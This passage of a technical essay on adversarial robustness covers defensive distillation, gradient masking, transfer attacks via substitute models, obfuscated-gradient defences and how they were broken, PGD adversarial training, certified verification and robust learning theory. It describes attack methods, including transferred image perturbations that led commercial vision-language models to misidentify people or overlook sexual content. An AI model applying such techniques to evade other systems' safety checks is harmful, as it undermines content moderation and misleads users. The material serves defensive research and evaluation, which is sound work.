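The results looked excellent. Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, chosen using the derivatives of the network's outputs, and stops after 112 changes. They tried to make the network misclassify each of 100 test images as each of the nine wrong labels. At temperature 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on handwritten digits and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. They wrote that it was "not clear" how even an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt the attack. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness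 of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the gradient vanished

The calculation with the factor 1/T holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. A network trained at temperature 100 can have logits 100 times larger than those of a network trained at temperature 1, and so produce the same probabilities and the same loss.

Suppose an ordinary network separates the correct label from a wrong one by a logit gap of 10, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.00005. At temperature 100, the same probability requires a gap of 1,000. When the temperature goes back to 1, the gap stays at 1,000, so the wrong label's probability becomes e^−1000, or about 10^−434. The smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10^−45, so the computer stores zero. The softmax is saturated, with one output at exactly 1 and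 the rest at exactly 0.

The gradient disappears along with the small probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is pᵢ − 1 with respect to the correct label's logit and pᵢ with respect to every other logit. When the softmax is saturated and gives the correct label a probability of 1, all of these derivatives are zero. Backpropagation multiplies them by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so the gradient at the pixels is zero too. The logits still change when the pixels change, but an attack can't detect this from the gradient of the loss.

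In the original paper, the average size of the gradient at temperature 100 was below 10^−40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10^−38, and one would expect gradients this small from a saturated softmax.

### The refutation

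Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published in the same month as the second favourable report. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. They then divided the logits by 100 before computing the gradient, which restores the gradient without changing the network's answers.

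With this correction and two small changes to how the attack selects pixels, Carlini and Wagner made the distilled network give digits a chosen wrong label in 96.4 per cent of attempts, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time and changed 45 pixels. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

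In August Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed with three stronger attacks, which measure the perturbation by the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the number of changed pixels. Their L2 attack looks for a small perturbation that also lowers

max(largest other logit − zₜ, −κ),

where t is the label the attacker wants and κ is the lead that the attacker wants it to have over the others. Since this objective uses logits directly, saturation has no effect on it. All three attacks succeeded every time on distilled networks, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

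Distillation did force the attacker to make larger changes. For a randomly chosen target label, the average L2 perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The digit results support this better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the average perturbation nearly doubled but was still small.

In the original experiments on digits, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 reduced the old attack's success rate from 91 to 0.45 per cent. Carlini and Wagner found the same decline with the old attack, but with their L2 attack the temperature had no effect on the average distance to an adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature had therefore disrupted the old attack without making the networks more robust. Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why the fast gradient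 sign method still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by the temperature.

The defence's inventors conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and proposed a variant.

### A model that outputs only its top label

A thought experiment by Goodfellow and Papernot shows why this kind of defence can't work even when it hides the gradient perfectly. Suppose a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes these numbers, so the attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. If the same classifier reports only its most likely label, almost every tiny change leaves the answer at "airplane", so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the picture.

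But the classifier still gives every picture the same label as before. The same perturbations cause errors in both modes, so the robust accuracy is unchanged, although the perturbations are harder to find. A distilled network comes close to this in practice, since its stored probabilities are often just 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest.

Goodfellow and Papernot call this strategy gradient masking. They found that adversarial training with single-step attacks, which take little compute, also produced it by accident. OpenAI's post adds that training a model to resist attacks, without specifying how, seems to produce gradient masking easily. This is understandable, because if training only checks whether a given attack fails, a network whose adversarial examples the attack can't find does as well as a network that has none.

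### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker who can't get a useful gradient from the target can get one from another model. Adversarial examples often transfer: an input made to fool one model also fools another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* to build an attack that needs only the labels the target gives to inputs the attacker chooses.

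They tested it on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically and hosted on its own servers. They did not know the classifier's architecture or weights. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then used the substitute's gradients to find where its output changed fastest, and moved each image by 0.1 per pixel according to the sign of the gradient for the label MetaMind had given. They had MetaMind's classifier label the new images and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the number of images, which reached 6,400 after six rounds. Using random noise as the queries instead did not work, probably because noise doesn't resemble the inputs the classifier was made for.

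The resulting substitute classified only 67 per cent of digits correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for MetaMind's classifier. But when Papernot and colleagues used it to perturb test images with the fast gradient sign method, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72 per cent of them wrong. The figure was 84.24 per cent with a substitute that started from 150 standard test images instead of the hand-drawn digits. These perturbations were large, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, though people could still read the digits. Using logistic regression as the substitute, the researchers also fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of their adversarial examples, respectively.

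Hiding a model's gradient doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradient instead. Goodfellow and Papernot report that transferred adversarial examples often fool distilled and adversarially trained models even when a direct attack fails. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this for distillation by raising κ, which makes the model used to create the examples more confident in the wrong label. Once κ reached about 20, nearly all adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary digit networks trained on separate halves of the data. A distilled network was somewhat harder to fool, and transferring nearly all of the examples to it from an ordinary network took a κ of 40.

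### Why attacks transfer

A substitute imitates its target, so the two should have some similarity. But adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained separately, on different data and with different architectures. This would be hard to explain if each network had its own random defects.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These are patterns in the data that predict the label but that people do not notice or understand, and that a small perturbation can reverse. One example would be a faint texture that occurs more often in photographs of cats than of dogs. Training for accuracy encourages a network to use this texture, and if another network trained on similar photographs uses it too, an attacker who changes the texture fools both.

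Their best-known experiment tests this directly. They perturbed ordinary training images until a standard network assigned each one a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new dataset is full of mistakes, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on this dataset did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When the new labels are chosen at random, only the perturbation connects a training image with its label, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also help a network recognise real cats.

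This is good evidence about transfer, but it doesn't fully explain why adversarial examples exist. The random networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied also have adversarial examples, even though they have learned no features from data. The two kinds of feature may also be less distinct than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as more robust ones, and that attackers can use this to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer very well.

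Both views count against hiding the gradient as a defence. If the weakness comes from patterns in the data, other models trained on similar data will share it, and an attacker can study it in those models.

### Nine defences in 2018

By 2018 researchers routinely tested their defences against strong attacks that take many gradient steps, and new defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the field's main conferences, that claimed but did not prove robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. One of the nine proposed a detector of adversarial examples rather than a defence in the strict sense. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Staying within each paper's own threat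 model, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Missing | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Missing or random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector based on local distances | Missing or incorrect | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
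| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | Digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The accuracies cannot be used to rank the defences, because the datasets and the permitted perturbations differ. For defences that could be combined with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone.

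Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient backwards. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example. They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

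Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the network by making the attack used in training ineffective.

Other defences change the image at random before classifying it. One resizes it slightly and pads it with zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. A perturbation made for one combination may fail for another. The defence's designers reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent with their strongest attack and called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible". But the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it at each step from a random sample of combinations. This method, known as Expectation over Transformation,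 reduced accuracy to zero.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN first move the image towards one that a generative model is likely to produce, and then classify the result. This takes so many steps of computation that the gradient can vanish when it is calculated back through them. The approximation used against thermometer encoding was enough to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent.

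Defense-GAN is the one defence that Athalye and colleagues defeated only partly. They found adversarial examples among the images its generative model can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged and misclassify them. The actual defence alters images imprecisely, and its errors often made this attack fail. A different attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

### Later re-evaluations

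After 2018, designers more often tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but they could still miss attacks that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although the designers had attempted adaptive attacks and knew what a good evaluation required.

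Breaking a defence in this way takes expert work. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues began to test whether language models could do it. Their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, gives a model published defences to break. The agents they tested broke most of the defences written as teaching exercises but only a small share of those from real research code.

Transfer attacks also still work, including on commercial systems whose weights and gradients are hidden. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed images to mislead several public versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They then showed the images to six commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify a person or overlook sexual content, the success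 rate ranged from 22 to 100 per cent. The attack combined ordinary gradient steps with a transfer technique from 2016. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose old methods to show how little an attacker needs, so their figures are lower bounds on the danger.

Zhang and colleagues note, however, that images made to override a model's safety training transfer unreliably to other models, whereas images that make a model misidentify what they show transfer well. They suggest that models with different architectures still share low-level ways of representing images.

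### What a failed search tells the defender

When the gradient is zero, a search that follows it never leaves the original picture, so the highest loss it finds is the loss on that picture. The search would also fail if there were no adversarial examples nearby, so the defender can't tell from this failure alone whether there are none or the search missed them.

Some checks can show when an attack's search for adversarial examples is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues recommend comparing attacks whose relative strength should be known. Many gradient steps should do at least as well as one, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one using a substitute model. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed the second of these checks in the paper that introduced it, where accuracy was 80 per cent under the direct attack but 67 per cent under a transferred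 one. Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient search misses. Larger perturbations should succeed more often, and every attack should succeed when the perturbation has no limit. A defence that fails any of these checks has probably disrupted the attack's search, but passing them all does not verify that the defence is robust.

The optimisation argument describes this difficulty. With a theory of where the loss is highest in the ball, or a proven upper bound on the loss there, Papernot and colleagues could have seen in 2015 that the adversarial examples were still there, though better theory would not have made the distilled network more robust. The coverage argument is hardly needed to explain these failures, since nearly all of the errors lay close to ordinary pictures.

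Two of the nine defences from 2018, both forms of adversarial training, did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not get their accuracy below what the designers had claimed. But the accuracies of 47 and 15 per cent also come from searches for adversarial examples, which can miss some, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

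## Adversarial training against the strongest attack that can be computed

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made no attempt to hide the gradient. They trained a network on the most damaging perturbations they could compute, and theirs is the network that kept an accuracy of 47 per cent on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. They began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

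min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(f(x + d), y), over all allowed d.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and training tries to solve the outer minimisation. Statisticians have studied such min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. If the minimum is close to zero, the loss is small for every allowed perturbation of almost every example, so no attack within the threat model can do much damage. The inner maximum has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but for a deep network one has to search for it.

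### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an L-infinity ball works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its value in x, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
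4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

(The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss rises.) On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to 8 on the 255-step brightness scale, and each search during training took seven steps of size 2. After each search they updated the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data.

The fast gradient sign method takes only one such step, and training against it fails. A network trained that way correctly classified 90.3 per cent of clean images and 95.1 per cent of single-step adversarial examples, but none of the examples made with PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces, which is a case of gradient masking. The network trained against PGD correctly classified 45.8 per cent of examples made with a 20-step version of the attack.

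### What Danskin's theorem would justify

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, but the training step holds it fixed when computing the gradient. John Danskin's theorem of 1967 gives conditions under which this is correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all allowed perturbations of one image when the weights are θ, and let d* be the perturbation that achieves it at the current weights. If the loss is smooth in θ and d* is unique, the gradient of φ at the current weights equals the gradient of the loss with d* held fixed. This is because the loss at d* never exceeds φ and equals it at the current weights, so the two functions touch there without crossing and must have the same slope.

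A search that finds only a local maximum doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations, within which the local maximum is the highest point. The training step then makes progress against an attacker confined to that set, but the loss may still rise elsewhere in the ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) includes a case in which a perturbation that is not a true maximum gives a zero gradient, which stops training.

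Even an exact search may not be enough. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that any worst perturbation, unique or not, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample in which the step raises φ at every learning rate. A step can raise φ even with just two equally bad perturbations, A and B. Suppose the network has two weights, u and v, and the loss is 1 + 2u + v under A and 1 − u + v under B. At u = v = 0, both losses are 1. A gradient step against A changes u by −2t and v by −t for some small t, which lowers the loss under A to 1 − 5t but raises the loss under B, and therefore φ, to 1 + t. Reducing v alone would have lowered both losses. The corollary's proof wrongly assumes that if φ rises along the gradient, it must fall in the opposite direction, but φ can rise in both directions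 where two losses tie.

Adversarial training can also be set up as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns, each playing the best reply to the other's last move. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this process may never converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. This doesn't contradict the convergence results for linear classifiers, which concern gradient descent on the worst-case loss rather than alternating best replies.

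The justification for adversarial training is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, as expected if the training steps usually move in a direction that reduces this loss.

### A hundred thousand restarts

They also examined how much the search might be missing. For several test images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball and ran it from each until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss dipped between maxima, so they were distinct. Yet for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the losses at these maxima were close together, with no outliers, though they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

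Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compare the idea with cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power. This partly answers the optimisation argument. Nobody had derived where the maxima lie, but the experiment indicated how high they typically are, which is useful for training.

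It gives no upper bound, however, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist. If 100,000 independent runs find no such maximum, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.003 per cent of random starting points lead to one. But a share that small can still surround a real adversarial example. In a picture with 3,072 pixel values, a region half as wide as the ball in every pixel takes up 2^−3072 of the ball's volume, or about 10^−925. If a high maximum attracted only the runs that began in such a region, random restarts would almost certainly never find it.

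The accuracy figures in the same paper also show that more searching finds more errors. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, one PGD run of 40 steps reduced the trained network's accuracy to 93.2 per cent. Twenty runs of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3 per cent, fooling the network on several hundred test digits that the single run had missed. Runs that reach similar losses on a histogram can still differ in whether they fool the network.

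The similar heights of the maxima can also complicate training. When many separate perturbations produce nearly equal losses, a training step against one can increase the damage done by another. The steady fall in the training loss suggests that this seldom matters much in practice, but Danskin's theorem does not explain why.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020. Its best-known task uses CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. This makes it harder for a defence to score well by weakening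 a single attack, though an adaptive attack may still find errors that AutoAttack misses.

Robustness has improved slowly since 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from about 71 to 73.71 per cent. The paper's network classified 93.68 per cent of clean images correctly, so an attacker could still cause errors on about another 20 per cent. Networks not trained to resist attacks classify nearly 100 per cent of clean images correctly.

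This took a great deal of computing. A ten-step attack on every training image makes each training step about nine times as expensive, and CIFAR-10 has far too few photographs for the purpose. Bartoldson and colleagues generated hundreds of millions of artificial ones with diffusion models. To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on datasets of various sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For artificial images as good as real ones it is

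loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and images shrink the first two terms, but E remains however large the network and dataset become. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network had used a little over 10^21, so this forecast extrapolates across a factor of nearly a billion.

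Three members of Bartoldson's team then tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and got about 64 per cent right on average. If people would get all the other images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these labels and those of GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In one case the attack had altered a picture of a horse so that people, too, saw something else. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

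This weakens the premise of the benchmark, since on these small, blurry images a ball of radius 8/255 evidently sometimes includes pictures of another class. If a network correctly changed its answer for such a picture, the benchmark would count that as an error. The agreement between the two figures of 90 per cent is less persuasive, though, because the study had three participants, all of them authors, and tested them on perturbations aimed at one network. Earlier research had found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the human figure would probably change if the networks improved. Even if one accepts the ceiling, nearly two thirds of the gap between 73.71 per cent and a perfect score consists of errors that people would not make.

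The problem also persists outside the benchmark. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used perturbed images to mislead commercial models, and they describe visual robustness as still largely unsolved.

### Training against one norm and testing against another

All of these scores apply to L-infinity perturbations, and there is no general reason to expect the robustness to carry over to other norms. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, about 0.031, contains the L2 ball of the same radius but no larger L2 ball. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single pixel value by about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Training against L-infinity attacks within this limit never includes such an image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore claims that adversarial training works well "at least" against the kind of perturbation used in training.

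Mądry and colleagues tested their own networks in this way and reported that the digit network kept quite good accuracy under L2 perturbations of size up to 4.5, large enough to confuse people. Their inspection of the network gives reason to doubt this result. They found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which compared a pixel with a threshold. Thresholds suit handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, because a change of 0.3 cannot turn black into white. But a pixel below the threshold has no effect on the filter's output, so its gradient is zero even when a larger change to that pixel would matter. An L2 attacker is allowed to make that larger change, but PGD has no gradient to guide it there. The measured accuracy may therefore be partly due to PGD missing adversarial examples that exist.

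A limit on the size of the change can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier defence whose designers claimed 70 per cent accuracy against L-infinity changes of 0.7. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

### Learning theory with an exact adversary

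Learning theorists ask how many examples a learner needs to become robust, and they assume that the worst perturbation can be found. In robust PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, each input x comes with a known set of allowed perturbations, which can be a norm ball or any other set. A classifier makes a robust error on x if it mislabels any member of that set. Because this definition covers every allowed perturbation, theorists can prove results without identifying the worst one.

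The learner is given a class of classifiers, such as all networks of a certain shape, and its performance is compared with that of the best one in the class. The VC dimension v is a standard measure of how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the members of the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in the plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3. For ordinary learning, a finite v is enough. A learner that picks the member with the fewest errors on a sufficiently large sample will do nearly as well on new data as the best member.

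The corresponding robust method picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample, and adversarial training approximates this method. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that the robust method can fail even when v is 1 and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. For some such classes, every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class, fails.

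An example with 2m pictures, all with the correct label 0, shows why. For every set S of m of these pictures, the class contains a classifier that outputs 1 on one perturbed copy of each picture in S and 0 everywhere else, and no two classifiers use the same copy. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because any two copies either always get the same label or never both get a 1. Suppose the data come from only m of the pictures, chosen at random. The classifier whose S consists of the other m pictures makes no robust errors on these data. A proper learner that has seen m/2 of the pictures must output a classifier that fails on m pictures, and can at best choose them from the 1.5m it has not seen. A third of those 1.5m belong to the data, so on average the classifier makes robust errors on a third of the data. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size is enough.

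An improper learner can avoid this problem by outputting the majority vote of three different classifiers from the class. At most one of them outputs 1 at any point, so the vote is always 0, which is correct. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that a similar approach works in general, using boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and combines their votes. A chapter title in Montasser (2023), *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, summarises the result: classes with finite VC dimension are robustly learnable, "but only improperly". However, the 2019 bound on the number of examples was roughly proportional to v times the dual VC dimension, a related quantity that can be exponential in v.

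Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) removed this extra factor in September, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, reaching a robust error rate of r takes a number of examples proportional to v/r, plus a term for the desired confidence. This holds for any sets of allowed perturbations, and ordinary learning needs the same number up to a constant. Montasser had independently published the same result for this case slightly earlier.

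Their method, binomial bagging, makes subsets of the training data by keeping each example with probability one half. It trains an exact robust classifier on each subset and takes a majority vote. To see why this works, leave out each of the m training examples in turn and call an example hard if the vote of the classifiers trained without it is wrong somewhere in its perturbation set. Fix one such point for each hard example, and let q be the number of hard examples. The proof counts errors at these points:

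- A classifier whose subset includes a hard example is right at that example's point, since it makes no robust errors on its own training data. An error there reveals that the example was left out.
- Because the vote was wrong, at least a quarter of all 2^m subset classifiers are wrong at any given hard example's point. It follows that at least one classifier in sixteen is wrong at q/5 or more of the points.
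- A particular pattern of q/5 errors requires q/5 particular examples to be missing, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets can produce it.
- A class of VC dimension v can produce only about (2.72q/v)^v different patterns.

The number of patterns grows polynomially with q, while the number of subsets corresponding to each pattern shrinks exponentially. The patterns can account for one classifier in sixteen only if q is at most 60v. With a VC dimension v of 1,000 and a million training examples, at most 60,000 examples, or 6 per cent, can be hard.

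Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when each is measured on its worst-case data distribution. They note, however, that robust learning does need more on some distributions. Adversarially trained networks also tend to do much worse on new data than on their training data. If training continues for too long, their robust error keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images, which researchers call robust overfitting.

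Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, come closer to practice by analysing gradient descent on shallow ReLU networks. They prove that adversarial training with early stopping can get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on the data. But they too assume an attack that always finds the worst perturbation, so none of these theorems applies directly when the attack is PGD.

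### The cost in computation and size

Exact binomial bagging trains 2^m classifiers. It is possible to train on only a sample of the subsets, but the number of training runs may then grow with the dual VC dimension. Montasser's 2026 paper proves that, for some classes, a learner that can only call an exact robust training procedure needs about that many calls, however much data it has. Nobody can carry out such a call exactly for a deep network.

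Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn argued in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that the main obstacle might be computation rather than data. They constructed a task with two labels on which a simple linear classifier does well on ordinary inputs. A robust classifier also exists, and a learner with unlimited time could find it from a modest number of examples. But no efficient algorithm can find it if it learns about the data only through approximate averages, as most practical training methods essentially do. The task is artificial, and nothing indicates that recognising pandas is similarly hard. But it shows that such algorithms can't always learn a robust classifier efficiently, even when one exists and they can efficiently learn an accurate one.

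Robust networks may also have to be larger, because a boundary that must keep clear of a ball around each training point is more complicated than one that only separates the points. Mądry and colleagues found that very small digit classifiers trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after adversarial training from 79.4 to 87.3 per cent and accuracy under attack from 43.7 to 45.8 per cent.

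Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason in 2021 with their law of robustness. The law concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. A function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change its output abruptly. A model needs roughly m parameters to fit m noisy training examples. Under the law, it needs about m times n parameters to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded, where n is the number of input values. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, that product is about 154 million. The law assumes that the inputs come from a suitably spread-out distribution, and it gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters may still be fragile.

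Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, that is, whether low robust error on the training data leads to low robust error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for arbitrary data distributions. It starts from an earlier result that a function fitting m noisy examples, each with n input values, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of m^(1/n). It then proves that analysing robust loss over the whole class of functions leaves this order unchanged. If the analysis covers only functions with small loss, the bound also depends on the size of the allowed perturbation. The general bound is very weak for images. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 input values, m^(1/n) is about 1.004, and a million times as many examples would raise it only to about 1.008.

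## Certified defences that prove a prediction constant around one input

A certificate rules out adversarial examples that a search might have missed. The verifier has to prove that the correct label's logit stays above every other logit throughout the ball around the input. It can compute the correct logit's lowest lead over each of the others exactly, which means solving the attacker's problem, or it can find a lower bound on each lead.

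### Exact verification

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when it returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and linear programming can find the lowest lead among all the perturbations that produce those states. A verifier could in principle repeat this for every combination of states, but a network with only 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

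*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this work by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The algorithm represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and searches for values that describe an adversarial example in the ball. At first the two variables may contradict each other, for example with an input of −1 and an output of 2. The algorithm repairs these contradictions one at a time, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. If no case has a solution, the ball contains no adversarial example.

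Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. For one of these networks, they examined L-infinity balls of five sizes around each of five inputs. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the recommendation stays the same within a radius of 0.01, and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. At another, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. Because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong.

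Exact methods have been hard to scale. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none had verified a network with more than about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size could be verified only if their training had limited what they could express. Work on exact methods continues with *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which verifies convolutional networks.

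### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that the general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A ReLU network can represent any such list. Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

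1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last neuron adds up the clause values, so with n clauses the output can reach n only if some choice of inputs satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding which outputs a network can produce would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

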